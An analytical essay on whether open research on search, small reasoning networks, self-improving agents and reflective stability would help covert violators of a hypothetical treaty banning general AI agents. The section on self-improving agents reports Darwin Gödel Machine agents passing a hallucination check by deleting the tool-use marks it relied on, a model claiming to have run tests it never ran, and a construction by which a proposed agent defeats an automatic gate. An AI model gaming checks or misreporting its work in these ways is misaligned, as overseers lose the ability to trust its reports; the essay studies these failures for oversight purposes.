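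A covert laboratory that used models as researchers would still be limited by its shortage of chips, because AI researchers are most useful to whoever has the most chips to run them on. The economists' formula for research effort assumes that human researchers use none of the computing that experiments need. If models did all the work, the laboratory would have to divide its chips between researchers and experiments. The formula has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles the output. Cutting the chips by a factor of 1,000 would therefore cut research effort by the same factor, however easily researchers can substitute for experiments. With a fixed human staff and the more optimistic estimate of substitution, a laboratory would keep a third of its effort after the same cut.

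Open-weight models could still make human publications less dangerous. A ban would slow rediscovery by ending most human research in the area, but a violator whose model was good at research would depend less on human work. If the model could work out a result in a week, publishing that result would save the violator only a week.

The effect should be greatest for routine results, such as a small improvement to an optimizer or a proof of a clearly stated conjecture. It may be greater for theorems than for training methods, because a model can search for a proof without also needing chips for a long series of experiments.

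Somebody still has to choose what to work on. OpenAI says of its own laboratory that "people still set our research priorities", and Kirgis and colleagues' agents fell short on work that took more than engineering. Suppose a violator has twenty possible approaches, only one of which works, and testing each takes three months on its hidden chips. Trying them in random order would take an average of 10.5 trials, or about two and a half years. A paper that identified the right approach would cut this to three months.

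If AI researchers shorten each trial to one month, the whole search takes 10.5 months, and the paper saves 9.5 of them instead of 28.5. The paper is then less dangerous in absolute terms, but it still removes nine-tenths of the search. A theoretical result would rarely identify the right approach so decisively. If it ruled out half of the candidates, the violator would need 5.5 trials on average and save five months.

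The figures are invented, and an experienced researcher would do better than choosing at random. A model might eventually do better still, which would shrink this remaining advantage of published theory too. But models could also make old theory easier to use. Few people read work on agent foundations, and a violator's small staff might never find the one relevant theorem. A model that can search the whole literature is much less likely to miss it.

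## Ideas about search and reasoning that needed little computing

An old theorem is worth finding in the literature only if someone can turn it into a capable system. In 2002, three researchers proved a theorem about slot machines. Five years later, a program that grew out of the same line of work beat a professional Go player on a small board. In 2025, two tiny neural networks outscored many large language models on visual puzzles. A violator with sixteen chips could have tested the ideas that led to the Go program and to the two networks.

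### A rule for slot machines

A gambler faces several slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. Every play on a poor machine costs money, but a gambler who settles on a favourite too soon may never find the best one. The gambler's regret is the total amount lost, on average, by not playing the best machine every time. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, under mild conditions, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of plays.

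Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple rule, UCB1, that keeps regret logarithmic from the start. It works for any machines that pay between 0 and 1. The gambler tries each machine once, then always plays the one with the highest value of

mean reward + √(2 ln n / n_j)

where n is the total number of plays so far and n_j is the number on that machine. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the gambler learns more about a machine.

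Suppose that after 100 plays, machine A has paid an average of 0.6 over 80 plays and machine B an average of 0.5 over 20.

A: 0.6 + √(2 ln 100 / 80) = 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94

B: 0.5 + √(2 ln 100 / 20) = 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18

The gambler plays B, although it has done worse so far. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the gambler would play it 29 times in a row before going back to A.

The proof depends on the size of the bonus. At play n, the chance that a machine's average exceeds its true mean by more than the bonus is at most 1/n⁴, and the same goes for falling short. Such errors are so rare that the gambler picks a poor machine mostly because it has had too few plays. If Δ is the gap between a machine's true mean and the best one's, about 8 ln n / Δ² plays are enough to expose it. Adding up the losses gives a limit on regret of

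8 × Σ (ln n / Δ) + (1 + π²/3) × Σ Δ

where the sums run over the inferior machines. For two machines that pay 0.9 and 0.6 on average, the limit is about 308 after 100,000 plays and 370 after a million. A gambler who chose at random would lose about 15,000 in the first 100,000.

Auer and colleagues tested their rules on at most ten simulated machines at a time, which takes very little computing. A variant of UCB1 with a smaller bonus did much better than UCB1 in nearly every test, though they could not prove a limit on its regret. An older method, which sometimes picks a machine at random, usually did best when they tuned it carefully.

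### From slot machines to Go

A planning program has a similar problem. It can simulate what might happen after each possible move, but the possible futures multiply so fast that it can explore only a few of them.

*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) treats each position in the tree of possible futures as a separate row of slot machines, one for each move. Its algorithm, UCT, runs thousands of simulated games. It chooses a move at each position by a version of the UCB1 rule, and after each game it updates the average result of every move it made. Most simulations go to moves that have done well, but the rule's bonus for less-tried moves keeps the others from being abandoned too early.

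The 2002 proof did not cover this, because it assumed a machine's odds stay the same. In a tree, the average result of a move drifts as the program gets better at choosing the moves that follow. Kocsis and Szepesvári worked backwards from the ends of the tree and showed that a suitable bonus can account for the drift. With enough simulations, the chance of choosing the wrong first move falls towards zero.

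"Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning" tested UCT on artificial game trees and on steering a sailing boat in shifting winds, but not on Go, where a typical turn offers about 200 legal moves and nobody had found a good formula for judging who was ahead.

Go programmers adopted the idea almost at once. The makers of the program MoGo published a version of UCT for Go in the same year, and in 2007 MoGo beat a professional, Guo Juan, in a fast 9×9 game. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a later review, the strongest traditional programs had ranked at 6 kyu on a popular Go server. Zen, a program that used the new kind of search, reached 4 dan, which is nine ranks higher and put it in the top 5 per cent of the server's 30,000 or so ranked players. On the full 19×19 board, programs still needed a head start of six or more stones to beat professionals.

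This is good evidence that a planning algorithm can spread quickly once others see a use for it. UCB1 was published four years before UCT adapted it for planning, so an official applying the draft treaty's test in 2002 would have been looking at a paper about slot machines.

But it is unclear how much the theorem itself contributed. The review traces the new search methods to two 2006 papers, one by Kocsis and Szepesvári and the other by Rémi Coulom. MoGo's programmers got their best results by setting the exploration bonus to zero. They had found a way to share information across the tree, so each simulation improved the estimates for many moves at once, which made it less necessary to try neglected moves on purpose. The proof that UCT finds the best move no longer applied, because it requires a large enough bonus. MoGo also relied on hand-written patterns and records of expert games. A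 violator who had read Coulom's paper but not the regret bound might have been at very little disadvantage.

### What AlphaGo Zero still needed

Beating the best human Go players on the full board took another seven years or so, and large neural networks in addition to search. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It combined tree search with one network that suggested moves and another that estimated who would win. DeepMind (2017) explained that early versions of AlphaGo, including this one, first learned from thousands of human games.

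*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Its single network starts with random play and improves by playing against itself. The program runs 1,600 simulations before each move, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, which makes the next round of search stronger. During a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest sum of average value and a bonus that shrinks each time the search tries that move. This rule has the same structure as UCB1, except that the bonus is larger for moves to which the network gives a higher probability.

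The final ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

| Player, with five seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which also used human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

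Search added 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network alone was close in strength to AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors. Silver and colleagues also found that a newer network design added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about another 600.

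The training took a great deal of computing for a program that plays one board game. The strongest version played 29 million games against itself over 40 days. If a game lasts 200 moves, with 1,600 simulations per move, the network evaluated about 9 × 10^12 positions. A network of that size needs roughly 3 × 10^10 operations per position, so the total is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need about a year and a half to do that.

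DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). In these games, as in Go, the rules specify exactly what every move does and who has won. UCT likewise assumes that the planner already has a simulator of its world. Someone building a general agent has no such rules for negotiating a contract or running a laboratory, and the closest substitute is a large model trained on an enormous amount of data. Better search makes good use of such a model, but a violator would still have to train or download one.

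### Two small networks that solve puzzles

The newer case used far less computing. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives two or three examples of a grid before and after an unstated change, and the solver has two attempts to make the same change to a new grid.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that a network with only 27 million parameters, trained on no text, scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a slow module and a fast one, an arrangement based on the brain. The fast module runs for several steps while the slow one stays fixed. The slow module then uses the result to update once and gives the fast module a new starting point. After a few such cycles the network produces an answer, and it can repeat the whole process to improve that answer.

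Training a network that loops like this normally means storing every step and working back through them all. Wang and colleagues avoided this with a theorem from calculus. If the loop settles on a stable state z*, the effect of a parameter θ on that state is

∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ × ∂F/∂θ

where F is one turn of the loop, J measures how strongly its output depends on the state it started from, and I is the identity matrix. This requires only the final state. They simplified further by replacing (I − J)⁻¹ with I, so the memory needed for training does not grow with the number of steps.

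"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" describes its training data as about 1,000 examples, which is accurate but easy to misread. The set consisted of 960 puzzles, and the researchers made up to 1,000 variants of each by rotating or flipping the grids or swapping colours. It included the worked examples from the 400 puzzles on which they later tested the model (HRM), but not the answers to the test grids. For each test grid, HRM solved 1,000 variants and submitted the two most common answers.

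The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), the work of a single researcher, followed four months later. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced the two modules with one two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, above most language models she compared it with, including DeepSeek-R1. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a contest that gave TRM its first prize for papers, the model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It revises the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and goes through this process up to 16 times.

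Others quickly took up the approach. By November 2026, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) could cite about ten more papers on recursive models of this sort.

### Which part did the work

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that it keeps off the internet, so nobody could have trained on them. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The second score means little, since *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the harder set, treats scores under 5 per cent as probable noise.

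ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about 5 percentage points, and HRM's extra computing may explain some of that. Repeated attempts at an answer mattered much more. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revising during training. A network trained with revisions scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one attempt at each test puzzle.

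HRM also learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another. When ARC Prize trained it only on examples from the 400 test puzzles, without the other 560, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent with the full set. Each puzzle has its own label, and HRM learns what to do with a grid by learning what the label means. It cannot attempt a puzzle whose label it has not seen, so it needs more training for every new batch of puzzles. ARC Prize suspects the method will not generalise.

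The run on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, including training, cost $148.50. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this buys about 74 chip-hours, or less than five hours on sixteen chips. On chips as fast as H100s, that is at most about 10^20 FLOP. A violator could do such work well below the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that TRM beat, took some 40,000 times as much computing to train. But R1 can also write programs and explain a legal document, and neither small network can do anything similar.

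The small networks also did not stay competitive for long. The table compares ARC-AGI-1 scores, though they come from different sets of puzzles. ARC Prize verified the two scores from 2026.

| System | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, June 2025 | 27 million | 40.3% (32% on hidden puzzles) |
| TRM, October 2025 | 7 million | 45% |
| OpenAI's o3 at medium effort, May 2025 | Undisclosed | 53% |
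| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Undisclosed | 98% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Undisclosed | 97.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 52 cents per puzzle, compared with $1.48 for HRM, but HRM's figure includes its training and Gemini's does not. Still, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a very small network can need far more computing than its number of parameters suggests, because it runs the same layers many times on many versions of each puzzle.

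HRM and TRM lend some support to the argument about violators, because a small team, and then one person, found methods that cut the computing needed for a difficult task by a huge factor. But the task has exact answers, and the methods achieved this reduction by giving up everything else that a language model can do. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, but it is unknown whether the benefit of repeated revision would grow or disappear in a system that also had to handle language and the outside world.

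### What people learn from little data

Two narrow successes do not rule out a general method that needs little computing, and anyone worried about one can point to how efficiently people learn. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 100,000 times as much text. People also need little practice with new problems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that an average online worker solves 77 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, without practising on a thousand variants of each.

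This gap is one reason Scher and colleagues worry that a new kind of AI could undermine a ban. For a rough calculation, suppose the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of one H100, though the true figure could be a thousand times higher or lower. Twenty years of thinking and learning would then take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in three years. A violator who knew how to make chips learn as people do could therefore train a general agent on the hardware that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

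One objection is that children learn from far more than words, since they also see, touch and experiment. A deeper objection is that evolution gave them a head start by shaping their brains over hundreds of millions of years. But that head start cannot consist of detailed knowledge, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, thousands of times less than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Evolution must have passed on something more like a way of learning and a rough plan of the brain, and a violator would very much want a description of that.

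In the simple model, human learning is evidence that E*, the effective compute a violator must reach, could be very low. But it provides almost no evidence about r, the resources needed to discover the method, because evolution may have needed an immense amount of trial and error to find it.

HRM shows how hard it is to turn knowledge of the brain into a design. Wang and colleagues called the brain "a compelling blueprint" and gave their network two speeds of processing to match it, but ARC Prize's tests suggest that this feature made little difference to performance. The trained modules did differ in complexity by a ratio of about 3, close to the 2.25 measured between regions of the mouse cortex, though the researchers cautioned that this was only a correlation.

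## Theories of self-improvement and reflective stability

People designed the Go programs and the small puzzle solvers, but a violator with few chips and few staff might prefer a program that designs its own improvements. Theorists have long asked how such a program could work, and whether it would keep its original goals while it changed everything else. Their answers could help someone build a self-improving agent or keep one under control.

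### A program that proves its improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and a proof searcher that looks for useful changes to the code. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the rewards. The machine's utility u is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

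u = expected value of r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)

where r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the end of the machine's life. The searcher writes a possible rewrite and tries to prove a target theorem:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

As soon as the machine finds a proof that a rewrite is worthwhile, it runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. The proof does not have to give the value of rewriting or of not rewriting. If a one-second change would double the speed of a routine that the machine will use for years, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile.

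If the machine keeps its present code, it can still adopt any better rewrite that its searcher finds later. A proof of the target theorem therefore implies that switching now is worth more than waiting for any such rewrite, so Schmidhuber calls the switch globally optimal. This result assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the switch is optimal only relative to those axioms, the machine's resources and its current searcher. The machine must also ignore any rewrite that it cannot prove to be an improvement, and Gödel showed that every consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

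Finding the proofs is the practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many short proof-writing programs and divides the time among them in proportion to their probabilities. If a program with probability P needs f steps to write the right proof, the search takes about f/P steps. The search is efficient in a technical sense because the factor 1/P doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task, but that factor can be enormous. Suppose the programs use sixteen equally likely instructions and the shortest useful one is 25 instructions long. Then 1/P is 16^25, or about 10^30. Even at one operation per step, sixteen H100s would need about six million years to finish the search.

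Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could in principle speed up its own proof search, but only after finding a first proof by the slow method. He left open which theorems a designer should supply at the start to avoid this delay. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the systems that followed them dropped the requirement for proof.

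*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why proving that a change to a coding agent is an improvement would remain difficult even with faster computers. Whether the agent benefits from a new testing tool, for example, depends on how its language model was trained, and a tool that helps the model in one set-up may hinder it in another. Nobody has axioms from which to prove what effect the tool will have.

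In its current form, the Gödel machine gives a builder an ideal to imitate but no way to reduce the computing needed. It gives an overseer a precise account of one kind of reflective stability, because the machine may change its goals only if it proves that the change is better by its existing goals. But this requirement protects whatever utility function the designer wrote, including a mistaken one, and places no limit on the machine's power. Schmidhuber sees no reason why a Gödel machine should not build itself better hardware.

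### Replacing proofs with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps the idea of a self-editing program but judges each change by test scores. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that gives the model a command line and a file editor. The agent can rewrite this program but not the language model, which was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment. Each round has four steps.

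1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, studies one of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

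1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks but already has nine such children is about as likely to become a parent as an untried agent that solves a fifth of them. As with the gambler's slot machines, the formula favours good performers without abandoning the rest.

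Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tried versions with parts of the design removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
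| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. When the original agent wrote all the changes, and so never got better at writing them, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents write the changes added the other 11 points. These figures are approximate, because they come from samples of the tasks and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot. The final agent scored 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot set.

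The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the same money would rent sixteen chips for about four weeks. The comparison is rough because the researchers were paying for access to commercial models, but it suggests a violator could afford a similar search using an open-weight model. The DGM involves no training, so the draft treaty's limits on training would not stop it, although Article VIII might restrict the research.

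It is less clear what the violator would gain. The final agent performed about as well as the best hand-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best closed ones. Its improvements were mostly practical, such as a more precise file editor and making several attempts and choosing among them. Some transferred well to other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the final agent scored 59.5 per cent. But on Polyglot, the gain from the DGM's changes shrank to little more than one percentage point when the researchers switched to Claude models.

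Such a system could in principle also rewrite the code that trains its language model. Zhang and colleagues left this out because training takes so much computing power. Under a ban that lets people run existing models, a violator would want to take this step most, but the training would need the chips that inspectors are looking for.

The DGM could not change how it chose parents or managed its archive. Later systems gave agents more freedom. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system in which the procedure for modifying agents is also editable, with reported gains in several fields. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while it works on a task.

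### How a self-improving agent gets past its tests

Replacing proofs with tests creates a new problem for keeping the agent reliable. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it had not. They had the software mark each real use of a tool, and treated any copy of those marks in the model's own text as a sign of the fault. After only two modifications, one line of agents reached a perfect score by removing the marks, which they had been told to leave alone, so the check could no longer detect the fault even though it was still there.

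The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and such gaming was more common when they did not. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, explain why hiding a check can help without solving the problem. They call an automatic check on proposed rewrites a gate. Suppose a gate always gives an answer, and the present agent p fails at some task. A proposed agent q can run the gate on itself and behave as follows:

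- if the gate accepts q, then q fails at the task;
- if the gate rejects q, then q succeeds.

The gate's output for q is wrong either way, so no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Hiding the gate makes q harder to construct, but q still exists. A gate that requires proofs, like the Gödel machine's, never accepts a bad rewrite if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must fail to accept infinitely many good ones.

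Real tests have time limits, which block this trick because q would run out of time while simulating the gate. But an agent can still get worse while passing the gate. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each rewrite makes it fast enough at one more task but unable to solve another, and passes the gate because the score rises. After five rewrites its score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks it can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five.

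An overseer can use this result directly by periodically repeating the tests with a longer limit. Moser and colleagues also point out that their impossibility theorems apply only to fully automatic gates, so they don't cover a person who reviews changes. A builder could take the same precautions, but would learn nothing from the theorems about how to make an agent improve faster. The theorems are worst-case results and do not show that any particular system will fail.

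### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

An agent may also want its own assurance that a rewritten version of itself will pursue the same goals. Researchers say an agent tiles if it keeps approving successors similar to itself, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, the central question is how the original agent can trust that later generations will keep similar goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff studied this question in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They found that a theorem from 1955 blocks the simplest solution.

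Let T be a consistent proof system at least as strong as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Write □X for "T proves X". Löb's theorem states:

if T proves (□X → X), then T proves X

T can prove "if T can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. This is surprising because anyone who trusts T would expect that sentence to be true for every X.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then X", or □S → X. Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Suppose T proves □X → X.

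1. If T proves S, then it also proves □S, because it can check its own proof. Together these give X. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □X.
2. T proves □X → X by assumption, so it proves □S → X.
3. But □S → X is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
4. T can check that proof, so it proves □S.
5. From □S → X and □S, T proves X.

If X is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □X → X means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this only if it could also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and a Gödel machine cannot prove the assumption that its optimality theorem depends on.

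Now consider an agent A that acts only when it can prove in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor, B, which follows the same rule with the same proof system but will work in places that A cannot foresee. Before building B, A has to prove that whatever B does will be safe. A knows that B will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe. To get from there to the conclusion that b really is safe, A needs

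□Safe(b) → Safe(b)

for every action b that B might take. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It would have to check all of B's possible decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that it would be much easier for A to approve a single decision than to vouch for every judgement B might ever make. A cannot do the latter even though it agrees with B about all the axioms. Real computers don't escape the problem by having limited memory and time, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for programs with such limits.

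### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give A a stronger system than B. A can use T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true, and B can use plain T. But B's successor would then need a still weaker system, so the agent's reasoning would weaken with each generation. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can approve only ten generations.

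Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions that avoid the decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* summarises each as producing an endless sequence of agents that can justify activating the next, with none falling below a chosen level of strength. The paper also suggests that a machine might accept limits on which parts of its own code it may rewrite. This could satisfy an overseer, but it would restrict a builder who wanted the machine to improve everything.

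Other researchers changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like S. The problem extends well beyond machines that prove theorems, because most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

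*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether agents should rely on proof at all. It notes that AI began to succeed after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning. An agent's proofs about the outside world also depend on assumptions about how likely different worlds are, so they are no more reliable than a statistical estimate. This criticism was fair in 2014 and is stronger now, because nobody can write the behaviour of a large neural network as a short list of axioms.

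Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99 per cent sure that its successor reasons well without proving it, but Armstrong did not show that it would approve successors like itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results to that effect for agents that maximise expected utility. The results use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything. The paper gives safety as the reason for wanting such results.

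### Probabilities for unproved theorems

An agent that reasons with probabilities about its own code needs probabilities for mathematical claims, such as "this program will never delete its backups". Ordinary probability theory helps little here because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns such probabilities and improves them over time.

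The algorithm resembles a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for the sentence. As a theorem prover keeps producing proofs, simple trading programs look for patterns in the prices. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the algorithm values shares by considering every combination of true and false that the proofs so far allow. A sentence that nobody can prove or disprove can therefore still have a sensible price.

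Many other properties follow from the rule about traders. The algorithm learns to predict patterns among theorems long before it could prove them individually. If the distant digits of π look random, it eventually gives each one about a one-in-ten chance of being a 7. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, which is close to what an agent needs to trust an improved version of itself.

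None of this would help a violator save compute. The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, and its calculations cover every combination of truth values that remains possible. A hundred unrelated sentences have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, which is the same unworkable number as in the Gödel machine example. Most of the guarantees also hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that might be. The algorithm produces only beliefs, so someone would still have to build an agent that uses them to choose actions.

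An overseer gains more, though still not a working tool. Logical induction shows that a reasoner can trust its own future judgement without running into the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, so an overseer need not assume that a self-improving system must either prove its successor safe or change itself blindly. The older theory might even help someone stop a system. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses subtle weaknesses that very capable AI systems might have. For example, an agent that encounters a proof that it will take a certain action can go wrong by accepting the proof or by being willing to defy it.

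### What builders have taken from the theory

The Gödel machine has influenced people who build self-improving agents. Zhang and colleagues took its name and aim but dropped its central theorem. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* lists two other systems named after and inspired by the Gödel machine, Gödel Agent and the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is better evidence that a theoretical ideal can help a builder decide what to try. It rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, not just by its own test score, and its designers present this as an approximation to the Gödel machine. The two methods do resemble each other, because the Gödel machine's target theorem also values a rewrite by everything that would follow from it.

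But the designers could have learned the same lesson from experiments. In the DGM's run on SWE-bench, the line that led to the best agent twice passed through agents that scored lower than their parents. The rule for slot machines took four years to reach a planning program, while the idea behind the Gödel machine could not be put to use for more than twenty, until there were capable language models. That delay also suggests that builders lacked capable models rather than theory.

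There is no comparable example for Löb's theorem, tiling agents or logical induction. The DGM paper cites Schmidhuber and an essay by Yudkowsky on the risks of AI, but none of the work on those three subjects. Moser and colleagues do discuss the Löbian obstacle in a paper about the limits of self-improvement. The public record is incomplete, because companies keep many methods secret and MIRI stopped publishing by default in 2018. Still, if this theory had helped builders in practice, at least one of the many published self-improving agents would probably use it.

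### Loyal agents and careless violators

The best reason to expect a violator to want this theory is that a secret agent is useful to its owner only while it remains loyal. Suppose each rewrite carries a 1 per cent risk of corrupting the agent's goals. After eighty successive rewrites, the chance that this has happened at least once is

1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55 per cent

To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the violator would need to keep the risk from each rewrite to about 1 in 8,000. Testing could support that figure only after some 24,000 trials without a failure, and only if the tests could detect corrupted goals. The experiment with the missing marks gives little reason to assume they could. A proof that covered all later rewrites at once would therefore be extremely valuable.

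A ban could increase demand for these theories. Companies racing each other today have commercial reasons to accept some risk, but a lone violator might have no rival and more time to be careful. It could also hardly ask outside experts to examine its agent.

A careless violator doesn't need these theories. Half of the agents the DGM produced could no longer edit code, and the system discarded them. A violator who cares only about capability can do the same, and will find published code and test results more useful than theorems. A moderately careful violator also has easier options, such as reviewing every change or preventing the agent from modifying the most important parts.

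Even a careful violator could rely on little of the current theory. Its results describe agents with exactly specified goals, whereas the goals of a trained language model, if it has any, are somewhere in its billions of parameters. A theorem that an agent will preserve its utility function therefore doesn't help an owner who cannot say what that function is.

A result that applied to trained networks could matter to violators even if it saved no compute. Some governments may keep to a ban largely because they fear losing control of what they build. A convincing way to keep a self-improving agent loyal would weaken that fear, so publishing it could lead more governments to violate the ban and help those that already do. But it would also be much of what alignment researchers hope to find during a ban. If they kept it secret, other researchers could not check it for mistakes, and governments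 would have less reason to believe that it was safe to end the ban.

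## What secret weapons programmes took from open literature

No state has banned general agents, so there are no secret violations of such a ban to study. But governments have secretly broken treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, and inspectors, historians and former participants have described how they did it. If covert violators prize published knowledge, these programmes should have searched for it eagerly. That knowledge should also have brought them much closer to a weapon if it is dangerous.

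### Young physicists in a library

In May 1964, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began paying physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable people could produce a credible design this way, which would mean that many countries could too.

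David Dobson and David Pipkorn started the work, and Robert Selden soon replaced Pipkorn. According to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment*, the laboratory expected the work to take a year, but Dobson and Selden did not finish until the spring of 1967.

Selden recalled looking up every relevant subject in the library and following one publication to the next. Dobson said that what they found "greatly reduces the amount of preliminary experimentation you'd have to do". A violator with few chips would likewise want a paper on training methods to reduce the number of experiments it had to run.

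People still disagree about whether the design would have worked. A State Department notice called it workable, and Dobson and Selden were confident that it was credible even without a test. They were less confident about how far reading could take them, and the National Security Archive quotes them as seeing no way to design a more powerful thermonuclear weapon without testing.

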